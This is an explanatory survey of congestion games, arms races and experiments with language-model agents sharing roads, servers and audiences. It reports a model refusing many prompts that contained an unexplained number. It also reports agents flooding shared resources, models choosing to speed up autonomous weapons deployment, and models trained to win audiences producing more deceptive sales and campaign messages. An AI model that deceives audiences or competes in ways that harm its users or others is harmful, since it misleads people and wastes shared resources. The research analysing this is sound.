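### Learners tend to leave the worst equilibria

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this framework misdescribes what learning agents do. Part of their argument suggests that the classical upper bounds are too pessimistic.

At the bad equilibrium of the three-agent game, an agent's two choices take equally long only if the other two agents are certain to go the long way round. If each of the other two has even a 10% chance of using its own servers, the long way takes 5.1 seconds on average and the direct way 4.7. Agents that gradually shift towards whichever way is faster therefore move away from the bad equilibrium, and each one that shifts makes the direct way more attractive to the rest. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the standard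 examples behind the 5/2 ceiling all have this instability. In the three-agent game, gradual learners that start with any chance of going the direct way never reach the bad equilibrium.

Learning can still lead agents to other bad equilibria. In a two-agent game from the same paper, one equilibrium costs each agent 1 and another costs each agent 2. If the agents start from randomly chosen probabilities, they end up at the worse one about 26% of the time, so the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. In Ana and Ben's queue, flooding is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so an agent that learns well learns to flood. The instability result therefore weakens the case for treating 5/2 as a forecast, but it doesn't show that learning generally leads to good outcomes.

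### Positive delays with a negative coefficient

The 5/2 upper bound requires *b* in the formula *ax* + *b* to be nonnegative, because a negative *b* can reverse the inequality for a single server in the smoothness proof.

Ordinary equipment can produce a negative *b*. Piliouras and colleagues mention a machine that takes one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between. On this machine, *x* tasks take 2*x* − 1 seconds.

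Suppose that each of two servers takes 1 millisecond for one agent and 100 for two, a delay of 99*x* − 98 for *x* agents. Two agents that each choose a server by tossing a coin are at an equilibrium, because both servers have the same expected delay. They wait 50.5 milliseconds on average, instead of 1 on separate servers. Making the shared delay longer raises this ratio without limit. But this equilibrium is again unstable, and learners that start from almost any other mix end up on separate servers.

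The ratio can also grow without limit at equilibria that learners do reach. In the game where learners reach the worse equilibrium 26% of the time, subtracting 0.99 from each agent's cost in every outcome raises the ratio between the two equilibria from 2 to 101. Learners still reach the worse one just as often.

### When everyone overreacts

The most serious part of the challenge concerns a setting that theorists had considered safe. A large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each road grows as its traffic to the power *p*. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1.

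Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, had already shown that drivers can overreact when delays rise linearly with traffic. Drivers on the busier road all have a reason to leave it. If they all respond strongly at once, the other road becomes busier, and the next day they all switch back.

In the model, every driver uses multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate and knows how long both roads took the day before. If a share *x* of the drivers is on the first road today, the odds of a driver taking it tomorrow are today's odds multiplied by

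e^(−*a*(*x*^*p* − (1 − *x*)^*p*)).

The number *a* combines the learning rate with the size of the delays. It measures how strongly drivers react to a day on which everybody took the same road. The table shows the share of traffic on the first road when *p* is 1 and 60% of drivers start there.

| Day | Mild reaction (*a* = 2) | Strong reaction (*a* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
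| 3 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 99% |

With the strong reaction, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, and the average trip takes almost twice as long as it needs to. Once *a* exceeds 2^(*p*+1)/*p*, which is 4 for straight-line delays, drivers no longer settle into an even split, and almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle like the one in the table.

Piliouras and colleagues extend this to steeper delays. When all the traffic uses one road, the delay per trip is *N*^*p*, where *N* is the total traffic, compared with (*N*/2)^*p* at an even split. The delay on one road is therefore 2^*p* times as long, and the average delay over time approaches this multiple of the even-split delay as *a* grows. For delays that rise with the cube of traffic, the multiple is 8, whereas no equilibrium in any network with such delays and many tiny users has an average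 delay more than 1.90 times the optimum.

With a reaction of *a* = 4, the odds of taking a road again fall by a factof about 55 after a day on which everybody took it. That is abrupt for a learning algorithm, but not for a language model that reads yesterday's travel times and picks the faster road. The fifty GPT agents that nearly all switched roads together every morning did not use multiplicative weights, but their jam looks much like the right-hand column.

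If the two roads differ, heavy traffic produces chaos instead of a regular cycle. The split never settles, and slightly different starting points can lead to very different histories. Yet Chotibut and colleagues prove that, if delays increase linearly with traffic, the average share on each road over time converges exactly to its equilibrium share. All the extra travel time comes from fluctuations around that average, so monthly average shares would not reveal it.

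### What the step size decides

None of this contradicts Roughgarden's theorem, because these drivers have a lot of external regret. In the two-day cycle, a driver who had stuck to either road would have found it full on half the days and nearly empty on the others, and would have spent about half as long travelling. That gap does not shrink over time, so the drivers never meet the theorem's condition. The dispute is over whether agents in practice would meet it.

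The classical results assume that learning rates shrink over time or that agents set them low enough for the largest possible delay. Either way, agents eventually respond so gently that they stop overshooting. But the largest possible delay grows with the population, so agents in a big system must barely respond to the delays they actually meet. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with *m* routes and delays that rise as the *p*th power of traffic, the time needed to get regret down to a small fraction of the optimal cost grows at least as fast as *m*^(2*p*). When *p* is 4, going from two routes to ten multiplies this lower bound by about 390,000.

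The critics assume that agents learn at a fixed rate from the delays they experience. A well-chosen rate works in their model, as the middle column of the table shows. The ideal value of *a* is half the threshold for instability, but setting the rate to reach it requires knowing both the total traffic and *p*. At a fixed learning rate, *a* grows in proportion to traffic raised to the power *p*. If delays rise with the cube of traffic, 26% more traffic is therefore enough to push a perfectly tuned fleet into the cycle. If delays rise linearly, it takes twice the traffic.

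Chotibut and colleagues show that lowering a fixed learning rate only postpones instability, because for any rate, however small, some level of traffic destabilises the system. Learning rates that shrink over time do eventually stabilise the system if traffic stays constant. If traffic keeps growing, even slowly, the system can stay chaotic forever.

The critics' model also makes the strong assumption that all drivers update at the same moment with full knowledge of both roads. Chotibut and colleagues extend the instability to more than two routes and to drivers who differ from one another, and Piliouras and colleagues find chaos under a different standard learning rule. The result therefore does not depend on having two identical roads or on multiplicative weights. Staggered updates would probably dampen the swings, since fewer drivers would move in response to the same information.

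### What low regret still guarantees

The theorem still gives a bound for learning agents, but the bound depends on the regret they have actually had. An operator whose servers have straight-line delays, with no negative coefficients, can estimate each agent's regret from the logs. If the agents' average regrets add up to 10 seconds a round, their total wait averages at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 15 seconds. The operator can't infer this bound just from knowing that every agent runs an algorithm with a no-regret proof, because the proof may only guarantee low regret after more rounds than the system will ever run.

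A ceiling of 5/2 can also be too loose to be informative. If ten agents all choose the same one of two identical servers, and each server's delay in seconds equals its number of users, each agent waits ten seconds. An agent could have kept its expected wait to 5.5 seconds, whatever the others did, by tossing a coin to choose its server. Yet the total wait is only twice the optimum, and no behaviour in this system could make it worse, so staying under the 5/2 ceiling is no evidence that the agents are doing well.

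Low regret does not make a system predictable either. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents, each with two actions. Swap regret falls as fast as theory allows and every agent's average behaviour converges to a Nash equilibrium, but round-to-round play remains chaotic. The chaos requires a perfectly symmetric start. After a tiny disturbance, the agents end up in one of several repeating cycles, depending on the exact disturbance.

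## What happens when AI agents compete for a shared resource?

In price-of-anarchy theory, incentives cause the delays on shared roads and servers. But in experiments with language models, a large part of the loss occurs because agents that run on the same model and read the same information tend to make the same choice at the same moment, even when each would do better by choosing differently.

### Fifty drivers and one warning

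*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* tests this cleanly with a two-road game in which self-interest alone would do almost no harm. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the same road, or 60 minutes at an even split. Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari of the University of Tokyo ran each of the fifty agents as a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning. They compared four versions, running each ten times. Every morning, each agent received the rules, its own routes and travel times from the previous five days and, in most versions, a public broadcast.

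| Morning broadcast | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| Tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 |

Suppose most drivers used road A yesterday, so the tip names road B. An agent that reads the warning expects a rush to B and stays on A. Nearly all the others do the same, so B stays almost empty and the next morning's broadcast names B again. About 96% of the agents ended up on the same road. All ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds, although any agent in the jam could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

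Besides the even split, the game has an equilibrium in which every agent tosses a coin each morning, and the average trip then takes 60.8 minutes. The optimum is 60 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1. In the jam, the average trip takes 95 minutes, about 1.6 times the optimum. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) defines the *price of learning* as the cost of agents' current behavior divided by the lowest achievable cost. In this game it cannot exceed 100/60, or about 1.67, so the warned agents' result was close to the worst possible.

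The agents' stated reasons fit this account. In one run with the warning, 89% of them mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But stated reasons may not reflect what the model computes, and all the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

How badly the groups did also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but their groups never got stuck on one road, and the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to the average trip. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini: at a low or medium reasoning setting, no group got stuck, and the warned groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in every run at its default reasoning setting. The tip alone was enough to cause this, and the average trip then took about 92 minutes,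 so using a newer model that reasons more doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

Warnings helped when only some of the agents received them. In groups of 20 agents that saw yesterday's travel times, also warning five of them cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. About 70% of the agents that saw only travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with about 4% of the warned agents. A mixed group therefore splits more evenly between the roads than a group of either kind alone.

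### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve rooms of 20, with a bonus for short trips. The rooms stayed near balance. The average trip took 62.0 minutes when people saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and the warning. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes. The comparison is loose because the studies ran at different times and only the people had money at stake, but the gap is large.

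Some people nearly always took the recommended road, others nearly always avoided it, and the average person took it about half the time. The agents did not vary in this way. Among the warned GPT agents, 98 out of 100 took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the mornings.

A further 240 people then shared roads with GPT agents, in rooms of 20 that all received the tip and the warning.

| Agents in the room | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Room average |
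|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents in the group, the people learned which road was reliably less crowded and took it 91% of the time. If 15 agents use one road and five people use the other, the formula gives trips of 80 and 40 minutes, almost exactly what happened. This is not an equilibrium either, because an agent that switched roads would have cut its trip from 80 to 44 minutes. The agents hardly ever switched.

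The mixed room's average trip was 71 minutes, much shorter than the 96 minutes in an all-agent group. Compared with an even split, however, the people's trips were about 16 minutes shorter and the agents' trips were 20 minutes longer. A regulator or platform that looked only at averages would count the mixed room as an improvement and miss this difference. No agent in any mixed room averaged less than 60 minutes, whereas 129 of the 240 people did. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients' longer trips would have allowed the people who did not delegate to have shorter ones.

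### Same model, same input, same choice

Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act in many different ways. When 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic expects agents to act alike less often outside the laboratory, where they have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still more often than people do.

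Researchers call such similarity *algorithmic monoculture*. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes primary monoculture, the similarity that agents show by default, from strategic monoculture, which depends on incentives. The traffic jam looks like primary monoculture, since the incentives there reward agents for acting differently from one another. The paper also cites field evidence that access to generative AI has produced monoculture in cryptocurrency markets, so the problem may not be confined to experiments.

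*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found the same pattern without a misleading warning, when the shared information was correct and every agent ought to have used it. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, and there were two servers. Server A had broken down and then recovered, and could take six jobs a round, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B could take two jobs a round.

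To isolate the last decision, the researchers scripted the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained with one attempt each, then showed all nine a record of a successful request to A. Eight jobs could finish if seven agents chose A and two chose B. Four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) each sent at least 212 of their 216 requests to A, so only about six jobs finished and B was almost unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished an average of 4.9 jobs.

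All nine agents choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each has a six-in-nine chance of finishing and any one of them could have been certain of finishing by going to B. Seven at A and two at B is an equilibrium and wastes nothing, but the agents had no way to settle who should go where. If all nine randomise in the same way, in equilibrium each chooses A with 81% probability, and 7.3 jobs finish on average. Rational agents that could not coordinate would therefore have lost about 9% of the achievable work, while these agents lost a quarter or more.

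Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not remove the crowding. Adding an unexplained random number to each agent's prompt helped Sol and Gemini. When the nine Sol agents each had a different number, they finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6.0 without one. When all nine had the same number, they finished 5.1, because whole groups reacted to it together. Gemini improved from 5.0 to 7.25 with different numbers, but only to 5.5 with a common one.

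The different-number and common-number conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Each server's overall share of requests barely changed. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would therefore have found no difference between the two systems, even though one finished 7.25 jobs and the other 5.1.

The remedy did not work for every model. Haiku chose A every time, whatever number it had, and spread out only when the researchers gave it an explicit rule. Luna's choices hardly changed, and Opus refused many of the prompts that contained a number. Crowding does no harm when there is enough room. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, all the work that could have finished did finish, even though the agents still crowded onto A.

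Giving agents more information about each other can even cause crowding. In a version without a breakdown, the researchers showed Luna agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents chose server A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

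### Scarcity, and what the score rewards

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) asks whether better-equipped agents are better at sharing a scarce resource. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource, such as a charging slot or a radio channel, without knowing how many requests the resource can serve at once. Each agent has a very small language model (GPT-2, Pythia or OPT, with at most 410 million parameters) that reads the recent numbers of requests and predicts the next one. A separate program turns this prediction into the probability that the agent makes a request.

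Johnson compares five levels of agent sophistication. At the simplest level, each agent tosses a coin weighted so that requests equal capacity on average. The higher levels add trial-and-error learning, a variety of models, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least and identical models with learning overloaded it most. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

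Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the groups that agents form. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and overload becomes rare once each group fits within the capacity. The scoring rule may also explain part of it. An agent scores a point if it makes a request and there is room, or if it holds back and there is an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. With room for two, exactly two requests produce two winners and five losers, while three requests overload the resource but produce four winners and three losers. So when capacity is scarce, the agents' total score is highest in an overload. This stops being true when capacity reaches about half the number of agents.

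Three requests is even an equilibrium of a single round, because a requester that withdrew would end the overload and still lose its point. When the resource had room for only one request, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of the time, so most of them were doing well by the measure they were adapting to.

The coin-tossers are not at an equilibrium. When the resource has room for two, an agent that always made a request would win about 45% of the time against them, and one that always held back would win about 23%, so a self-interested agent would stop tossing the coin. If all seven randomise in the same way and none can gain by changing, each makes a request with a probability of about 34%. The resource is then overloaded in about 45% of rounds, up from about 32% with the coin-tossers. Johnson's advice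 to run "identical cheap firmware" when capacity is scarce therefore works only if nobody can replace the firmware on their own device.

The models in this study are also far weaker than any current assistant, so it provides little evidence about the effect of intelligence. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models, using groups of three or four agents that knew the capacity. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. They compare this with weighted coin tosses, which would cause an overload in 26% of rounds with three agents and room for one, and 31% with four agents and room for two.

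Flipping a coin is also what selfish agents would do here if they could not coordinate. With three agents and room for one, the equilibrium in which all agents randomise with the same probability has each making a request half the time, which overloads the resource in half of the rounds. The smaller models did roughly as badly as this, so only the larger models' extra overload needs another explanation. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents who reason similarly about the same history tend to make the same choice. They warn that the large and small models did not play under fully matched conditions, so the difference may have other causes.

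### When overuse is the equilibrium

In other experiments, agents overuse a resource because each gains by doing so. Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server that can supply 20 teraflops of computing power (20 trillion calculations a second) each round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops and does better work for its own users when it gets more. If the requests total *T* teraflops and *T* is above 20, the server gives each agent its request multiplied by (20/*T*)².

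If each of the five agents asks the server for 4 units of computing power, the requests total exactly 20 and every agent gets 4. If one agent asks for 8, the maximum, while the rest ask for 4, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If the other four ask for 8, an agent gets 2 by also asking for 8 and 1.2 by asking for 4. Asking for 8 is the best response whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium all five ask for 8 and get 2. The server then delivers 10 units in total instead of 20, so the price of anarchy is 2 when measured by computing power delivered.

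The researchers tried three prompts, each over five rounds. One put the agent's own quality first, one put avoiding the cuts first and one didn't rank the two. The last two reduced the waste compared with the first, but none of the three avoided the cuts, even though every agent received a report on allocations after each round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to lower theirs. This resembles the queue that Ana's and Ben's agents flood, except that here prompting the agents to care about the total partly helped.

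The job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded is probably another example. The agents sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, about one for every 20,000 requests, and they had no other way to coordinate. If all the others ask 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute will rarely find a free slot, so flooding is a best response as long as the agent loses nothing by asking. Anthropic doesn't report what an agent loses by asking or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the price of anarchy can't be calculated from the experiment.

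*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested whether language models reach a harmful equilibrium. Eighteen GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds on a network with Braess's paradox, in which adding a link makes every trip longer. Without the link, each of the two routes has a fixed cost of 210 plus 10 for every agent on it, and at equilibrium nine agents take each route at a cost of 300. The link lets an agent replace the fixed 210 with a second congested road that costs at most 180. Each agent therefore does better by using the link, whatever the others do, but when all 18 use it, each agent's cost rises to 360. A planner would send only a few agents over the link, for an average cost of 298, so the price of anarchy is 360/298, or about 1.21.

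How many agents used the link depended on how the researchers presented the history of the game.

| Who chose, and with what information | Average number (of 18) using the link |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full transcript with everyone's choices and payoffs | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, short summary of its own choices and its regret each round | 17.7 |
| Two standard no-regret learning algorithms | 13.8 and 13.9 |
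| People, in an earlier laboratory experiment | 14.8 |

With the link, agents given summaries were better at pursuing their own interest, but they generally earned lower payoffs than agents that read full transcripts. Without the link, summaries raised payoffs because the agents stopped rushing from one route to the other. The average number of agents on each route was close to nine in nearly every condition, so this crowding was visible only in the round-by-round record. Making agents better at pursuing their own interest therefore raises or lowers their payoffs depending on whether the equilibrium is good or bad.

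### Measured losses on real roads

Real road networks give a sense of how much selfish driving slows traffic when millions of people have had years to adjust. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) modelled trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common using the actual street layout. The price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30, at a realistic 10,000 vehicles an hour, and models of London and New York gave similar results. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that in all three cities the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates above 1 at intermediate levels and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

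*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found this pattern in the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research, where the ratio stays at exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. In light traffic, drivers barely delay one another. In very heavy traffic, the fixed part of each trip's travel time becomes negligible. If delays on all roads then rise with the same power of traffic, the total delay added by one more driver, including their own, is the same multiple of that driver's own delay on every road, so the split drivers choose also minimizes total delay. The pattern does not hold for every network, and the paper constructs one with three roads where the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

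The price of anarchy can also be 1 on a real layout at ordinary levels of use. Michailidis and colleagues calculated it for a simplified Amsterdam metro with 200 commuters and got 1.0 before the North–South line opened, after it opened, and with a planned extension. Total travel cost fell from 9,700 to 6,648 over these three stages, so the ratio does not measure how good a network is. It also leaves out inequality. In their simulations of commuters who learn by trial and error, faster learners gained more from new routes than slower ones.

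These figures come from models that assume drivers have reached an equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) gets closer to observed behaviour by using traffic data from Eastern Massachusetts to estimate where people travel and how they choose routes. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compares the recorded journey times of students in Singapore with the best times that Google's directions service offered. The ratio of recorded to best time is about 1 for public transport. For cars it is 1.40 if the benchmark assumes heavy traffic and 1.94 if it assumes light traffic. The higher figure overstates the loss, because no planner could give every student a nearly empty road at rush hour.

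The warned GPT agents' ratio of 1.6 is high compared with these numbers, particularly for a network of two identical roads where drivers only have to spread out. It exceeds the worst ratio in the Boston model, and groups of 20 people who received the same warning had a ratio of about 1.03.

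## When does serving a principal well turn into an arms race?

An arms race can start when agents compete for something that only one of them can have, such as a customer, a contract or a profitable trade. Whatever one agent spends on winning lowers the others' chances, so they spend more too, even though the prize stays the same size.

### What a contest wastes

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. Earlier theory had assumed that rivals would together spend as much as the prize was worth. In Tullock's contest, *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. An agent that spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* expects to gain

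*V* · *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises the expected prize by *V* · *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², and the agent keeps spending until that equals the unit's cost of 1. If all rivals do this and spend equally, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*. Each then spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain | Each would gain if nobody spent |
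|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

With ten rivals, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance at 100, and together they burn nine-tenths of the prize.

The lowest possible spending is zero, because the rivals could draw lots and one of them would still win. A ratio of costs would therefore be infinite, so the price of anarchy has to compare net value instead. The group could keep *V* but keeps *V*/*n* at equilibrium, so the ratio is *n*.

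No principal gains by being the only one to order restraint. If one of two rivals cuts its spending from 25 to 20 while the other stays at 25, the first rival's expected gain falls from 25 to 24.4 and the second's rises from 25 to 30.6. If both spent 20, each would expect to gain 30.

The amount wasted depends on how effort affects costs and who wins. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), if cost rises with the square of effort, ten rivals waste 45 of the 100 at stake instead of 90, because steeper costs discourage effort. The paper's own model predicts more waste because the rivals' actions determine the winner with certainty instead of shifting the odds. In that model, the waste approaches the whole prize as the number of rivals grows.

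Some competitive effort is useful. *The theory of contests*, a survey, includes the case of a cooperative whose members' labour produces the output they then divide. Sellers who compete by cutting prices also benefit buyers.

People often put in even more effort than the model predicts. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports a contest experiment in which contestants' effort stayed above the best response to their competitor's effort, with the largest excess in the first quarter of the experiment. Such a contestant would gain by putting in less effort, even if the competitor did not.

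### The race for trading speed

Stock exchanges offer the best-measured example of an arms race among rational traders. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago. Quotes for related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach them can trade at the old price. Even if every trader sees the jump at the same instant and has the same equipment, only one of them is first, so each has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection. Trading firms have invested in microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space at exchanges.

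Ordinary market data don't show these races, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the list of available quotes. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including failed orders, for nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, although the average race was worth only about £2.

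Six firms won 82% of the races and suffered 87% of the defeats, so they were mostly beating one another. But firms outside the top six paid for the races, supplying 58% of the quotes that racers took while doing only about 20% of the taking. Anyone who posts quotes must allow for such losses by charging investors more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues put the resulting tax at about half a basis point, or 50p on every £10,000 traded, and estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

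That $5 billion is the prize the firms race for, and the study doesn't measure what they spend to win it. As an illustration, six equal firms competing for it in Tullock's model would spend about $4.2 billion on speed.

Each firm is acting rationally by staying in the race. A firm that dropped out alone would give up its share of the prize, and in the model of Cramton and colleagues, a slow firm that posts quotes loses every race over them. The proposed remedy is to change how the exchange works. If it collected orders and executed them together, say every tenth of a second, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

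### When holding back costs the principal

Language models vary widely in whether they race. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario has the incentives of one of six simple two-player games. In each scenario, a model played one round against a copy of itself, with no communication. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

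That scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing serves the minister better whatever the rival does. Other scenarios are *stag hunts*, in which each side does best if both hold back, but holding back alone is risky, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The table shows the share of scenarios in which both copies made the choice that was best for the two sides together.

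| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

A model that served only its own side, and expected its copy to act sensibly, would race in the dilemmas and hold back in the stag hunts. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this. GPT-5.2 did nearly the opposite. Its racing in the stag hunts is hard to defend as good service, because the best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too.

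It is often unclear which game a real arms race resembles. Of the catalogue's risks, 604 involved several actors with interacting choices, and each of these fitted three of the six games on average. Whether restraint would benefit an actor can therefore depend on payoff details that a short description leaves out.

Models acted more selfishly when the stories included explicit payoffs. Equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that were best for both sides fell by 10.6. With payoffs but no story, models played the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas, which is close to the uniformly selfish play that Tewolde and colleagues found. So an operator who gives an agent a score to maximise may get a more competitive agent than one who explains what is at stake.

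Holding back also had a downside. When different models played each other, results were six points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome is that neither does. Here some attempts to help backfired. When the prompt described an agreement or messages indicating that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. Collisions rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Going straight was a best response to the information each agent had, and both agents had the same information. (A trusted mediator who gave each side private advice improved results most across the six games.)

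Competition between users can remove restraint even when many of them prefer it at first. Willis and colleagues simulated users who tend to copy peers who earn more. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), these groups scored 4% in a public goods game, 23% in a game about averting a disaster and 15% in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Groups of four scored 65%, 57% and 91% in the same three games.

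The disaster game shows that imitation can fail to reach a good equilibrium. Each player either contributes one unit or keeps it, and everyone receives two more units if at least half the group contributes. If nobody contributes, a lone contributor loses a unit and changes nothing, so mutual selfishness is an equilibrium. Exactly half the group contributing is also an equilibrium, because a contributor who withdrew would save one unit and lose two. That is the best possible outcome, so the price of stability in a single round is 1. The groups of 64 scored only 23%, about the same as the 24% they would have scored if nobody had ever contributed.

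Small groups did better in the other two games because some of them happened to contain only cooperative assistants. Users in those groups earned more than users in mixed or selfish groups, so others copied them. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperative assistants by chance.

Willis and colleagues also give a real-world example, in which crawlers competing to download training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline. A single operator that slowed its crawler would have waited longer for its data and probably would not have saved the sites.

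### Winning over an audience

In advertising and politics, agents compete for people's attention, and the people can be worse off for it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, picked the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then judged how often the messages were deceptive. These are the results for text feedback:

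| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the competitive gain wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

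Training itself has the structure of an arms race. A seller that keeps the untrained Llama model while its rival uses the trained one wins only about 44% of customers. If both sellers train, each returns to 50%, but buyers read more false claims.

Insisting on honesty might not put a seller at a disadvantage. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were about 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but won almost no extra customers. Llama did slightly better in sales with the simpler training method, winning 56.3%, and misrepresented products less often than with text feedback. El and Zou find that bigger gains usually went with bigger increases in harm, but they didn't test a trained model that stayed honest against one that didn't. In sales, at least, the deception looks more like a by-product of training than something the sellers needed to compete. Their summary also overstates the link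 between sales and deception, because it pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deception from a different training method.

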